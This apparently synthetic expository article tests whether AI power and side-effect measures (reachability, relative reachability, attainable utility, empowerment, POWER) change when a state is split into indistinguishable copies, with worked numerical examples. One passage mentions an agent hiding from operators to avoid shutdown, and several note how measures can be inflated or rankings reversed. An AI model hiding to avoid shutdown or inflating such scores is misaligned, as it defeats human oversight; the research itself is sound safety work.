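# Do measures of power count duplicate states? Reachability, empowerment and average optimal value when one state is split into indistinguishable copies

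## What is the duplicated-state test?

The duplicated-state test splits one state in a model into copies that no observer can tell apart, then compares a formal measure of power before and after the split. Such a measure is a formula that gives each state a number for how much an agent can bring about from there. Researchers use these measures to predict whether agents with arbitrary goals will keep their options open, to penalise an agent for needless damage, or to give an agent something to aim for when nobody has set it a task. Each measure is calculated from a model, which is a list of states with rules for moving between them, and a modeller can easily list the same situation twice under two names. The test does this deliberately to see whether the measure changes.

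In the example, an agent starts in a state with two buttons. The red button leads to state A, where a red lamp burns, and the blue button leads to state B, where a blue lamp burns. The agent stays forever in whichever state it enters. The example then replaces B with two states, B1 and B2. Both are also permanent and have a blue lamp burning, and no experiment could show an agent in B1 that it is not in B2. The agent seems to have gained no control over anything, so one would expect a measure of its control to give the same number as before.

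### The model underneath

The measures all use the Markov decision process (MDP), the standard mathematical model of an agent acting step by step. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) lists its five components: a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function, a reward function and a discount rate. The transition function P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that the agent lands in state s′ when it takes action a in state s. "Markov" means that this probability depends only on the current state and action.

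The reward is a number the agent collects at each step. Krakovna and colleagues assign it to a state and an action. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) assigns it to the state alone, written R(s), which is simpler for counting states. The discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, shrinks later rewards by multiplying a reward t steps ahead by γ^t.

A policy is a rule that picks an action in every state. Its value from s is the total discounted reward the agent can expect by following it:

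V(s) = E[ R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + … ], with s₀ = s.

The optimal value, V_opt(s), is the highest value any policy achieves. Suppose the reward is 0 in the start state, 0.3 per step in A and 0.8 per step in B, and γ is 0.9. The best policy is to press blue, which gives a reward of 0.8 from the first step onwards, so the start state's optimal value is 0.8 × (0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 0.8 × 9 = 7.2.

Power concerns what an agent could do under many possible goals, so it helps to set the reward aside at first. Turner and colleagues call a model with only states, actions and transitions a rewardless MDP. As a rewardless MDP, the two-outcome world has three states (start, A and B) and two actions. From the start, red leads to A and blue leads to B, each with probability 1. A and B are terminal states, meaning that every action taken there leads back to the same state. Because nothing changes after the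 first move, the numbers below do not depend on how far ahead one looks or how steeply one discounts.

### Three measures, before any split

The crudest measure is the reachable-state count, the number of states the agent can enter with positive probability:

N(s) is the number of states s′ for which some policy gives an agent starting in s a nonzero probability of entering s′ at a later step.

N is the number of different states the agent can reach from a given state. From the start state, red leads to A and blue leads to B, so N(start) = 2. The start state does not count because the agent can never return to it. From A, N(A) = 1.

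Something very close to this is in use. *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards* (Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques, 2021) describes training a helper agent to assist another agent, whose goals it did not know, by giving that agent more choice. One of the paper's definitions of choice, "discrete choice", is the number of states the assisted agent can occupy with positive probability after n steps of its own policy. The paper points out that this count ignores the probabilities. A state that the agent enters one time in a million adds as much to the count as a state it can enter at will.

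Empowerment comes from information theory. Think of the agent's action as a message sent into the world and of what follows as the message received. Empowerment is the most information, in bits, that can get through. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, introduce the idea by asking whether it is better to own a corkscrew. Most people would say yes without having any wine to open, because owning one leaves them prepared for more. The formula is

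E(s) = max over p(x) of I(X; Y | s), where I(X; Y | s) = H(Y | s) − H(Y | X, s).

Here X is the action, Y is the outcome, and H is entropy, the uncertainty about a variable in bits. The difference between the two entropies is how much one learns about the outcome from knowing the action. The maximum is over all probability distributions over the actions, so empowerment measures what the agent could do, whether or not it does it.

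Authors differ on what Y should be. Salge and colleagues use the agent's later sensor reading, so an influence the agent cannot perceive does not count. *Scaling Empowered Agents* (Ji, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses a future state of the environment. We call these sensor-level and state-level empowerment, respectively.

In the two-outcome world they coincide, because each terminal state has its own lamp. Let the agent press blue with probability p. The button fixes the outcome exactly, so H(Y | X, s) = 0 and the information is just

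H(Y | s) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

At p = 0.1 this is about 0.47 bits. It peaks at 1 bit when p = 1/2, so E(start) = 1. A longer horizon gives the same value because, although two presses allow four sequences, only the first press has any effect. Ji and colleagues sample the future state from the whole discounted run after the start, which also gives the same value because that run consists entirely of A or entirely of B. The result agrees with a general rule derived by Salge and colleagues, that empowerment in a deterministic world is the logarithm of the number of sensor states the agent can reach, which here is log₂ 2 = 1.

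POWER, which Turner and colleagues write in capitals to mark it off from the everyday word, starts from a view some philosophers hold, that power is the ability to achieve a range of goals. A reward function stands in for a goal. The optimal value measures how well the agent could do by that goal, and averaging it over many reward functions measures how well placed the agent is for goals in general. Turner and colleagues make two corrections to this average. They subtract the reward of the current state, since the agent has no control over already being there, and they rescale, because discounted totals grow without limit as γ approaches 1:

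POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[ V_opt(s) − R(s) ].

The expectation is over reward functions, so we have to choose a distribution for them. The simplest choice is independent and identically distributed (IID) rewards, where each state gets its own draw from the same distribution. Here we use a uniform distribution between 0 and 1. We calculate the result for the start state from the formula in three steps.

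1. The best policy goes to whichever terminal state pays more and stays there, so V_opt(start) = R(start) + (γ + γ² + …) × max(R(A), R(B)). The sum in brackets equals γ/(1 − γ).
2. Subtracting R(start) and multiplying by (1 − γ)/γ cancels everything except max(R(A), R(B)).
3. Both draws fall below x with probability x², so the larger one has mean ∫₀¹ (1 − x²) dx = 1 − 1/3 = 2/3.

POWER(start) is therefore 2/3 at every discount rate. At A, where the agent has no choice left, the same calculation gives 1/2, the mean of a single draw. Turner and colleagues give the same values for the expected maximum of one uniform draw (1/2) and of two (2/3).

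The unsplit world has a reachability of 2 states, an empowerment of 1 bit and an average optimal value of 2/3. These numbers are on different scales, so the test compares each only with its own value after the split. Turner and colleagues object to empowerment partly because its user must pick a horizon n, and they give a small example where empowerment depends on whether n is even or odd and does not converge as n grows. That problem does not arise here because the example ends in terminal states.

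### What "no observer can tell apart" means

Two states that look the same are duplicates only if they also have the same futures. Suppose B1 is as before, but every action in B2 leads to A. An agent sees a blue lamp in either state. After one more step, it still sees a blue lamp if it was in B1 but sees a red one if it was in B2, so B1 and B2 are not duplicates.

The exact definition sorts the states into classes, with every state in exactly one class. A sorting qualifies if any two states s and t in the same class meet two conditions:

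- s and t give the same observation;
- for every action a and every class C, the total probability of moving from s into C equals the total probability of moving from t into C.

Two states are duplicates when some qualifying sorting puts them in one class. *A Kernel Perspective on Behavioural Metrics for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) notes that there is always a trivial sorting, which puts every state in its own class. The interesting sorting is the coarsest one. All the duplicates of one original state form its class, and the label is the index that distinguishes them, such as the 1 in B1 or the 2 in B2.

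Both conditions hold for the original split, where the classes are {start}, {A} and {B1, B2}. The lamps in B1 and B2 match, and any action in either state keeps the agent inside {B1, B2} with probability 1. In the counterexample, B1 moves into the class of A with probability 0, while B2 does so with probability 1. Grouping the states differently doesn't help, because A has a red lamp and cannot share a class with a blue state.

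The second condition compares the classes of the next states, not just their lamp colours. Suppose we add a blue state C, so that B2 leads to C and only C leads to A. B1 and B2 now both lead to a blue lamp at the next step. But C moves to A and B1 does not, so C and B1 belong to different classes, and B2 therefore moves into a class that B1 never enters. The same reasoning, repeated one step at a time, separates states whose differences appear any number of steps later. The condition must also hold for every action. Suppose a button takes the agent back to the start from B2 but does nothing in B1. The two states are not duplicates, even if an observer never sees the button pressed and so notices no difference. An agent in B2 plainly has more control.

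The general name for this kind of equivalence is bisimulation. Milner and Park invented it around 1980 to study concurrent computer processes, and Larsen and Skou extended it to probabilistic ones. In *Model Minimization in Markov Decision Processes*, Dean and Givan (1997) applied the same way of partitioning states to MDPs and gave an algorithm that merges equivalent states.

The usual version for MDPs also requires equivalent states to yield the same immediate reward for every action, as in the definition given in *Adaptive state-action abstractions via rate-distortion* (2026). The duplicated-state test has to omit this condition. POWER supplies its own random rewards, and requiring equal rewards would decide in advance whether B1 and B2 should receive the same one, which is part of the question.

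Without rewards, the test relies more on the condition on observations. In *Domain Theory, Testing and Simulation for Labelled Markov Processes*, van Breugel, Mislove and colleagues (2005) study black boxes with buttons, where a tester can learn only whether a button works. They note that if no button ever failed, all processes would be bisimilar. In the two-outcome world, no action ever fails. Without the condition on observations, start, A and B could therefore all go into one class. Every action moves the agent into that class with probability 1, so the sorting qualifies and the whole world shrinks to a single state.

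The main theorem of van Breugel and colleagues makes "no observer" precise. In their theorem, a test is a finite tree of actions, with branch points at which the tester tries more than one continuation from the same position. Two states are bisimilar exactly when, for every such test, they have the same probability of passing. Checking a lamp also becomes a test if we add, for each colour, a button that works only where that colour shows and leaves the state unchanged.

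The branch points make this observer stronger than one who only watches. Castro, Panangaden and Precup, in *Equivalence Relations in Fully and Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, give an example with one action. From state s, a coin toss sends the process to one of two middle states that look alike. One always leads to a reading of 1 and the other to a reading of 2. From state s′, the process goes to a single middle state that looks like the other two, and a coin toss then decides the reading. Anyone who records complete runs will see the same sequences with the same frequencies from both states, yet s and s′ are not bisimilar. An observer who could stop the process at the middle state and replay it from there would get the same ending every time after s, but a mixture of endings after s′.

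Castro and colleagues prove that, conversely, bisimilar states always produce the same observable sequences. Bisimilarity is the stricter notion, and it is better for testing power measures. If a measure changes when a modeller adds bisimilar duplicates, nobody can object that a better-equipped observer would have told the duplicates apart.

Castro and colleagues also point out in the same paper that if the record of a run includes each state's identity, two separate but otherwise identical parts of a model come out as different only because their states have different numbers. They call this undesirable for anyone who wants to shrink a model, and they replace each state's name with the name of its class. Formulas for power that range over individual states are vulnerable to the same problem.

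### Three ways to split B

Replacing B with B1 and B2 doesn't specify what determines the label, and there are three natural answers. To keep the list of actions the same throughout, the unsplit world has a spare blue button, so two blue buttons lead to B. The spare button changes none of the three scores. The agent still reaches 2 states, still transmits 1 bit by pressing red half the time, and still chooses between two rewards.

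| Kind of split | Where the blue buttons lead | What happens afterwards | What fixes the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-chosen duplicates | The first leads to B1, the second to B2 | The agent stays where it is | The agent's action |
| Random duplicates | Each leads to B1 or B2 with probability 1/2 | The agent stays where it is | Chance |
| Forced cycle | Each leads to B1 | B1 leads to B2, B2 leads to B1, and so on, whatever the agent does | The passing of time |

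With agent-chosen duplicates, the agent chooses which of two identical states to enter. With random duplicates, chance picks the state as the agent enters, and the agent can't see the result. In a forced cycle, the duplicates follow one another in a fixed order, which the agent also can't see. All three versions extend to any number k of duplicates.

Each of the three splits satisfies both conditions. This is least obvious for the forced cycle, because B1 and B2 lead to different individual states. But each leads into the class {B1, B2} with probability 1, and the definition compares transitions only at the level of classes. The start states of the old and new worlds are also bisimilar, because either blue button led into B with certainty before the split and leads into {B1, B2} with certainty after it. An agent therefore cannot use any test of the kind van Breugel and colleagues describe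 to tell which of the two worlds it is in.

The agent can bring about the same observable futures with the same probabilities before and after any of these splits, so if a measure of control changes, the change needs explaining. The formula may be counting the modeller's names for states. Or the label may matter in a way that observations don't capture; somebody might, for instance, care which of two identical rooms the agent ends up in. This second explanation is most plausible for agent-chosen duplicates, because there the agent chooses the label. With random duplicates and a forced cycle, the agent has no say over the label, so a higher score could hardly reflect extra choice.

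The worry is partly practical. Ji and colleagues, who trained agents to seek empowerment in large simulated environments, warn that an agent may score highly by disturbing "controllable but meaningless variables". A label that the agent picks and nobody can ever read is a clear example. To address the problem, they restricted which variables count. In the survival game Crafter, they counted only the contents of the agent's inventory, and in one version of a task with an ant-like body and a ball, they counted only the ball's position. The number of states in a model is also open to dispute, which Thorstad (2026) illustrates in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* by replacing a single shutdown state with a network of similar ones. If a measure depends on that number, two modellers can describe the same agent in the same world and disagree about how powerful it is.

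## What do duplicates do to counts of reachable states?

Splitting B into k duplicates raises N(start), the reachable-state count of the two-outcome world, from 2 to k + 1, whether the duplicates are agent-chosen, random or in a forced cycle. With agent-chosen duplicates, each duplicate has its own blue button, so the agent can enter A or any of B1 to Bk. With random duplicates, the agent enters each one with probability 1/k, and the count includes every state the agent can enter with nonzero probability. In a forced cycle, one press of blue takes the agent through all k duplicates in turn. If k is 99, the agent scores 100, although it still chooses only between a red lamp and a blue one.

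The forced cycle also raises the count at a dead end. An agent in B1 passes through all the other duplicates and returns to B1, so N(B1) = k while N(A) is still 1. An agent that chose the next state with the highest count would press blue. With k = 5, it would even prefer B1 to a room with a count of 3, whose three exits lead to differently coloured lamps.

The forced cycle does not change discrete choice as Franzmeyer and colleagues define it, because the measure counts only the states reachable at the nth step, when the cycle has just one possible position. The count from the start therefore stays at 2. It still rises to k + 1 under the other two splits, provided that the assisted agent presses every button with some probability. A helper trained to raise this count could do so by steering the assisted agent towards whichever part of the world the modeller had described in most detail.

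Taking account of the probabilities doesn't automatically solve the problem. Franzmeyer and colleagues also propose "entropic choice", the entropy of the assisted agent's state after n steps. Suppose the agent presses red half the time and blue half the time, which gives 1 bit before the split. With random duplicates, A has probability 1/2 and each duplicate has probability 1/(2k), so the entropy is

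½ log₂ 2 + k × (1/(2k)) × log₂(2k) = 1 + ½ log₂ k.

With four duplicates this is 2 bits, as much as an even choice among four different lamps.

### Relative reachability

The penalty that Krakovna and colleagues proposed in 2018 uses a graded form of reachability. It is meant to stop an agent from doing needless damage while it carries out a task, such as breaking a vase that stands on the shortest path across a room. The reachability of state y from state x is

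R(x; y) = max over policies π of E[ γ_r^T ], where T is the number of steps π takes to get from x to y.

The discount rate γ_r is at most 1. If the best route always takes three steps, R(x; y) is γ_r³. If there is no route, T is infinite and R(x; y) is 0. Every state is zero steps from itself, so R(y; y) = 1. Krakovna and colleagues prove that as γ_r approaches 1, R(x; y) approaches the highest probability the agent can achieve of ever reaching y from x. The calculations below use this undiscounted version unless otherwise noted.

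One could penalise an agent by 1 − R(s; s′), where s is its current state and s′ is a baseline state, such as the one that would have resulted if the agent had done nothing. The trouble is that every irreversible action then gets the maximum penalty, whether it breaks one vase or a hundred. Relative reachability instead looks at every state x in the model and averages the losses:

d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) × Σ over x of max( R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0 ).

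|S| is the number of states in the model. Gains in reachability count as zero. The agent receives its task reward minus β × d, where β sets how much the penalty matters.

Krakovna and colleagues give an example with two vases and four states, one for each combination of broken and intact. Breaking the first vase makes two of the four states unreachable (the one where both vases are intact and the one where only the second is broken), so the penalty is 2/4.

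They also tested the idea in a small grid where a box blocks the agent's way to its goal. The shortest path pushes the box into a corner, where the agent can't move it again. A slightly longer path pushes it to the right, where the agent can still move it, though neither path lets the agent restore the starting position exactly. Agents trained with the simpler penalty pushed the box into the corner under every choice of baseline. Those trained with relative reachability almost always took the longer path, because more states become unreachable when the box is in a corner. Relative reachability works here by counting lost states, so its result depends on what the modeller lists as a state.

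We apply the formula to the two-outcome world, with the start state as the baseline. Before the split, the agent can reach all three states from the start. After pressing red, it can no longer reach the start or B, and after pressing blue, it can no longer reach the start or A, so each action has a penalty of 2/3. Splitting B in two gives the following penalties.

| Version of B | Penalty for red | Penalty for blue |
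|---|---|---|
| Unsplit | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Two agent-chosen duplicates | 3/4 | 3/4 |
| Two random duplicates | 2/4 | 2.5/4 |
| Forced cycle of two | 3/4 | 2/4 |

Both penalties rise when the agent chooses which duplicate to enter. An agent that presses red can no longer reach the start, B1 or B2. An agent that enters B1 can no longer reach the start, A or B2, even though it could never have distinguished B2 from B1.

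With random duplicates, B1 and B2 each have reachability 1/2 from the start. An agent that presses red loses access to the start (1), B1 (1/2) and B2 (1/2), a total of 2. An agent that presses blue and lands in B1 loses access to the start (1), A (1) and B2 (1/2), a total of 2.5. The reachability of B1 rises from 1/2 to 1, but the formula ignores gains, so blue has a higher penalty than red. In the forced cycle, red has the higher penalty, because an agent that presses blue still passes through both duplicates and loses only the start and A.

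### A reversal among ten states

Duplicates can also reverse a ranking. For example, suppose an agent stands at a crossroads in a world with ten states. Action a leads to the left hall and action b to the right hall, and the agent cannot return from either. The left hall leads to three rooms, X1, X2 and X3, and the right hall leads to one room, V. Both halls also lead to three more rooms, W1, W2 and W3. Every room is terminal and has a lamp of its own colour. The baseline is the crossroads, where the agent stays if it does nothing and from which it can reach all ten states.

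Action a makes one room, V, unreachable, which adds 1/10 to its penalty. Action b makes three rooms unreachable, which adds 3/10. Each action also cuts the agent off from the crossroads and the other hall, which adds 2/10 to both penalties. (An irreversible action always makes at least the state it leaves unreachable.) The full penalties are 3/10 for a and 5/10 for b. The shared 2/10 can't affect the ranking, so it is enough to compare 1/10 with 3/10.

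Replacing V with five agent-chosen duplicates, each behind its own door off the right hall, gives the model 14 states. Action a now makes five rooms unreachable, for a penalty of 5/14, while b still makes three unreachable, for a penalty of 3/14. This reverses the ranking, so if both actions bring the same task reward, the agent now chooses b instead of a. It gives up three visibly different rooms to keep access to five copies of one room.

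Suppose instead that a single door leads to a random one of the five duplicates, and that the agent then stays there permanently. Each duplicate has reachability 1/5 from the crossroads. The penalty for losing all five is (5 × 1/5)/14 = 1/14, and the original ranking holds. The table also includes a version in which the agent can leave a random duplicate and try the door again, and another in which the door leads into a forced cycle.

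| Version of V | Rooms lost by a | Rooms lost by b | Full penalty, a | Full penalty, b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsplit | 1/10 | 3/10 | 3/10 | 5/10 |
| Five agent-chosen duplicates | 5/14 | 3/14 | 7/14 | 5/14 |
| Five random duplicates, entered once | 1/14 | 3/14 | 3/14 | 5/14 |
| Five random duplicates, repeated tries | 5/14 | 3/14 | 7/14 | 5/14 |
| Forced cycle of five | 5/14 | 3/14 | 7/14 | 5/14 |

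With k agent-chosen duplicates, the two actions tie at k = 3 and the ranking flips for k ≥ 4. As k grows, the full penalty for a approaches 1 and the full penalty for b approaches 0, so a modeller could make the loss of X1, X2 and X3 look negligible just by describing V in more detail. Discounting doesn't prevent this, because all of these rooms are two steps from the crossroads. It multiplies all their losses by γ_r², which leaves the tie at k = 3.

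Duplicates also dilute every penalty because they increase |S|. Even when the agent enters a random duplicate only once, the full penalty for b falls from 0.5 to about 0.36. Dilution alone is fairly harmless if somebody tunes β afterwards, as Krakovna and colleagues did, trying eight values between 0.1 and 300 for each penalty in each environment. But β multiplies the penalties for both actions, so no positive value can undo a reversal.

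### When chance keeps the total the same

An agent that enters a random duplicate of V once gets exactly one of the five labels, so its chances of getting each label add up to its chance of entering V, which is 1. Relative reachability adds up these chances, so the five duplicates together count as much as V did. The raw count gives each duplicate a full point. From the right hall, the raw count rises from 4 (V and the three W rooms) to 8, overtaking the left hall's 6, while the probability-weighted total stays at 4.

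The same argument fails for agent-chosen duplicates because the formula maximizes over policies separately for each target state. One policy enters V1 with certainty, another enters V2 with certainty, and so on. No single policy can enter more than one of the five, but the sum includes the best results of five different policies.

Repeated tries have a similar effect on random duplicates. Suppose the agent can return from any duplicate to the right hall and use the door again. Its chance of entering V1 at least once in n tries is 1 − (4/5)^n, which is 20% after one try, about 67% after five and about 99% after twenty. With no time limit and no discounting, the probability approaches 1, and the same is true of V2 to V5. Each duplicate therefore has reachability 1, for a total of 5. The agent only has to keep using the door. It doesn't need to recognise V1 when it gets there, because T depends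 on when the agent first enters the state.

Discounting limits this inflation, since each new try takes time. Let h be the reachability of one duplicate from the right hall. Entering takes one step and succeeds with probability 1/k. Otherwise the agent needs another step to return to the hall, where it faces the same problem again:

h = γ_r × [ 1/k + (1 − 1/k) × γ_r × h ].

Solving for h and multiplying by k gives a total of

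k × h = γ_r / (1 − γ_r² × (1 − 1/k)).

For the unsplit room, the total is γ_r. With five duplicates, it is about 2.6 when γ_r = 0.9 and about 4.6 when γ_r = 0.99, the discount rate Krakovna and colleagues used in their experiments. For any number of duplicates, the total stays below γ_r/(1 − γ_r²), which is about 4.7 when γ_r = 0.9 and about 50 when γ_r = 0.99.

### Attainable utility

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, proposed a penalty based on reward functions instead of states. The designer supplies a set of auxiliary reward functions, and the penalty measures how much an action changes the agent's ability to do well by each of them:

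Penalty(s, a) = Σ over i of | Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, ∅) |.

Q_i(s, a) is the highest expected discounted total of the i-th reward that the agent can collect if it first takes action a in state s, and ∅ is the action of doing nothing. The agent divides the penalty by a scale, such as the sum of the Q_i(s, ∅) over i, multiplies the result by a constant, and subtracts it from the task reward.

The penalty counts gains in the agent's ability to collect auxiliary rewards as well as losses. Turner and colleagues give the example of an agent that expects its operators to shut it down. Hiding would leave it better able to collect every auxiliary reward than doing nothing would, so a penalty on losses alone would not discourage it.

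Whether duplicates affect this penalty depends on the reward functions. A reward for being in a room with V's lamp colour is the same in all five duplicates, so splitting V doesn't change the Q-values for that reward. But Krakovna and colleagues point out that attainable utility generalises relative reachability if each state has its own indicator reward, which equals 1 in that state and 0 elsewhere, and the agent can't return to that state later in the same episode. The highest total the agent can get from each reward is then the reachability of its state.

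With indicator rewards, splitting V replaces one reward function with five. If the agent chooses which duplicate it enters, action a now reduces the attainable total from 1 to 0 for five reward functions instead of one. Averaged over the 14 reward functions, the penalties for lost rooms are again 5/14 for a and 3/14 for the other action, so the ranking flips as before. Counting gains as well as losses makes no difference, because neither action makes any state easier to reach in the undiscounted version.

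The scale does help with random duplicates. The ten attainable totals at the crossroads of the unsplit world add up to 10, which gives full penalties of 3/10 and 5/10. With five random duplicates that the agent can enter only once, the sum is still 9 + 5 × 1/5 = 10, so the penalties stay the same, whereas dividing by |S| would dilute them. With agent-chosen duplicates, the sum is 14 and the penalties are 7/14 and 5/14.

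To measure attainable utility in their experiments, Turner and colleagues used 30 random auxiliary reward functions instead of indicator rewards. Each function gave every state a random number between 0 and 1, and they found that as few as five functions could be enough to prevent side effects in their small grids. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, 2022) reports that the method also works in more complex environments based on Conway's Game of Life. Random rewards avoid the need for one function per state, but they can still give V1 and V2 different numbers, so an agent that can choose between the two appears to have something to gain from choosing.

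### Later penalties

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues tried to derive a penalty from the simpler idea that side effects matter because we may want the agent to do something else afterwards (*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, 2020). They imagine that the agent will next have to reach a goal state drawn uniformly at random, so that each state has probability 1/|S|, and they reward it for remaining able to do so. In the ten-state world, the goal is V with probability 1/10, but after V is split into five duplicates, the goal is one of them with probability 5/14.

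The method adds an imaginary reference agent so that the real agent isn't rewarded for interfering with events it didn't cause. The reference agent starts from the state that would have resulted if the real agent had done nothing, and the future task gives a reward only once both agents have reached the goal. The paper shows that in deterministic worlds this produces the same incentives as relative reachability, so the flip with agent-chosen duplicates also applies to this method.

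With random duplicates, by contrast, splitting V makes it count for less, so an agent would have less reason to preserve access to it. The paper's formula treats the two agents' arrival times as independent, so each agent gets its own random label. If they enter once and stay, the probability that both reach V1 is 1/5 × 1/5 = 1/25. The five duplicates add up to 1/5, whereas the unsplit room gave 1 (ignoring discounting). Krakovna and colleagues discuss a possible remedy for chance events in general, comparing the two agents under the same random seed. If the seed gives both agents the same label, the total returns to 5 × 1/5 = 1. However, they say it is unclear how to do this outside a simulation.

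The weight 1/|S| also appears in Naiff and Goel's review *Low-impact agency* (2023), which writes relative reachability and attainable utility as two cases of one weighted sum. Naiff and Goel argue that any action changes the world enormously at the level of atoms, so a useful measure of impact has to depend on which changes people care about. If all states get equal weight, whoever draws up the list of states decides which changes matter. Krakovna and colleagues had already suggested unequal state weights and a version that gives partial credit for reaching similar states.

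*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) replaces the optimal values in the attainable utility penalty with arbitrary scoring functions, such as the judgements of smaller models. Duplicates then change the penalty only if they change the scores.

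## What do duplicates do to empowerment?

If the channel's output is what the agent senses, splitting B into k duplicates leaves the empowerment of the two-outcome world at 1 bit. If the output is the model's state, empowerment rises to log₂(k + 1) bits when the agent can choose among the duplicates, but stays at 1 bit when the duplicate is random. Random duplicates raise the reachable-state count but not empowerment, because empowerment subtracts the uncertainty about the outcome that remains once the action is known.

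### How capacity works

A channel is a table of probabilities p(y | x), with a row for each action x and a column for each outcome y. The environment determines the table, and the agent chooses only p(x), how often it takes each action. Shannon defined the channel's capacity in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948) as the maximum of H(Y) − H(Y | X) over all p(x).

One of Shannon's examples has four inputs and four outputs, which we can treat as buttons and lamps arranged in a ring. Each button lights either its own lamp or the next one, with probability 1/2 each. An agent that presses all four buttons equally often makes all four lamps equally likely, so H(Y) = 2 bits. Each button leaves 1 bit of uncertainty about the lamp, so the capacity is 2 − 1 = 1 bit. Shannon notes that the first and third buttons alone achieve this. These two buttons never light the same lamp, so an onlooker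 can always tell which one the agent pressed.

The logarithm rule for deterministic worlds follows from the same formula, because H(Y | X) is 0 there. The entropy of m possible outcomes is at most log₂ m, reached when all m are equally likely. The agent can make them equally likely by picking one action for each outcome and using those actions equally often. Empowerment is therefore log₂ m, where m is the number of outcomes that count as different under the definition.

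### States or sensor readings

Definitions of the output have differed from the start. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2014) write in *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* that early work set the agent's sensor equal to the whole state of the world, but that in general the sensor reading is a function of the state, possibly with added noise.

In their 2013 introduction to empowerment, Salge and colleagues calculate the five-step empowerment of an agent in a grid world with a box in the middle that it can push. If the agent senses only its own position, its empowerment is the same everywhere, as if there were no box. If it also senses the box's position, its empowerment is higher near the box, because two routes to the same square can leave the box in different places. The agent's actions lead to the same world states in both cases, but it can tell more of them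 apart when it senses the box.

Other papers use the state as the output. *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (Jung, Polani and Stone, 2010) introduces empowerment as influence that the agent can sense, but its formal definition uses the successor state. *Information-Theoretic Policy Pre-Training with Empowerment* (Schneider, Krug and colleagues, 2025) also uses the resulting state. By contrast, *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (2026) uses a future observation, which combines the observable part of the state with a reading generated in that state. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (Shah, Polani and colleagues, 2026) lets the user choose which parts of the state count by setting a matrix, and the identity matrix selects all of them.

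*The Geometry of Empowerment* (Ji, Levine and colleagues, October 2026) measures empowerment at the level of states. The output is the state at a random stopping time, which comes later on average when γ is closer to 1. The input is a "skill", which selects a whole policy instead of a fixed list of actions. The paper restates the logarithm rule from the 2013 introduction using the number of reachable states, whereas the original uses the number of reachable sensor states. The two numbers are equal in the fully observed worlds the paper studies, but they differ in a model with duplicates.

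### Splitting B

Sensor-level empowerment does not change under any of the three splits. The red button still leads to a red lamp and every blue button to a blue one, so the table of probabilities stays the same. This holds for duplicates in general. Castro and colleagues proved that bisimilar states produce the same observable sequences, so a split cannot change the probability of any sensor reading after any sequence of actions.

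State-level empowerment does change if the agent chooses the duplicate. With k blue buttons, each leading to a different duplicate, the world is deterministic and has k + 1 outcomes, so empowerment is log₂(k + 1). It is about 1.58 bits for two duplicates, 2 bits for three and 6.64 bits for 99.

With three duplicates, the agent achieves the 2 bits by pressing each of its four buttons a quarter of the time. The lamp is then red with probability 1/4, so its colour carries about 0.81 bits. The other 1.19 bits are about the label. To reach this higher total, the agent transmits less about the lamp's colour than the full bit it could transmit before the split.

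*The Geometry of Empowerment* defines empowerment using a random stopping time, which gives the same numbers apart from a constant factor. With probability 1 − γ, the process stops before the first move, so the output is the start state and carries no information. The unsplit world therefore has an empowerment of γ bits, and the world with k agent-chosen duplicates has γ log₂(k + 1) bits. At γ = 0.9, three duplicates raise the score from 0.9 to 1.8 bits.

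Ji and colleagues also prove a theorem that helps explain why duplicates count in full. Each policy produces a probability distribution over future states. Empowerment equals the distance from the best central distribution to the farthest distribution the agent can produce. Distance here means Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how easily samples distinguish two distributions. It compares probabilities state by state and ignores how alike the states are, so B1 is as far from B2 as it is from A. The paper gives an extreme case in continuous worlds, where empowerment can grow without limit even though all the futures the agent can reach are arbitrarily close together.

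There is still a limit on what duplicates can add. Csaky (2026), in *Prediction and Empowerment*, bounds the gap between the capacity to control a state and the capacity to control an observation of it. When the observation is a function of the state, the bound becomes

0 ≤ state-level − sensor-level ≤ the largest possible H(state | observation).

Someone who sees a blue lamp is uncertain among at most k duplicates, so the gain in empowerment is at most log₂ k bits. In the two-outcome world the gain is smaller, log₂(k + 1) − 1, because A remains a single state. If the modeller also splits A into k duplicates that the agent can choose between, there are 2k outcomes and the gain is exactly log₂ k.

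Splitting every state equally would barely affect comparisons between states, but uneven splits can reverse them. Salge, Guckelsberger and colleagues (2018), in *Accelerating Empowerment Computation with UCT Tree Search*, describe how an agent usually acts on empowerment. It calculates the empowerment of each state it could enter next and picks the state with the highest value. Suppose it can enter either a room with exits to four differently coloured lamps or the start of a two-outcome world with four agent-chosen duplicates of B. The first has a state-level empowerment of log₂ 4 = 2 bits and the second has log₂ 5 ≈ 2.32 bits, so the agent picks the second, even though it offers only two colours instead of four.

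### Why random duplicates add nothing

The proof for random duplicates uses the chain rule for mutual information. Write the final state as a pair (C, L), where C is its class and L its label. Then

I(X; C, L) = I(X; C) + I(X; L | C).

The first term is what the action tells us about the class. The second is what it tells us about the label if we already know the class. The rest takes three steps:

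1. If the class is A, there is only one state, so there is nothing more to learn.
2. If the class is B, each label has probability 1/k whichever blue button the agent pressed, so knowing the button does not help anyone guess the label.
3. The second term is therefore 0, and I(X; C, L) = I(X; C) for every p(x). The two sides must have the same maximum, which is the original 1 bit.

With four duplicates and an agent that presses red half the time, the entropy of the final state is 2 bits, the same inflated score that entropic choice gave this split. Pressing blue leaves 2 bits of uncertainty about the label and pressing red leaves none, so H(Y | X) = 1 bit. Subtracting this from the 2-bit total gives a mutual information of 1 bit.

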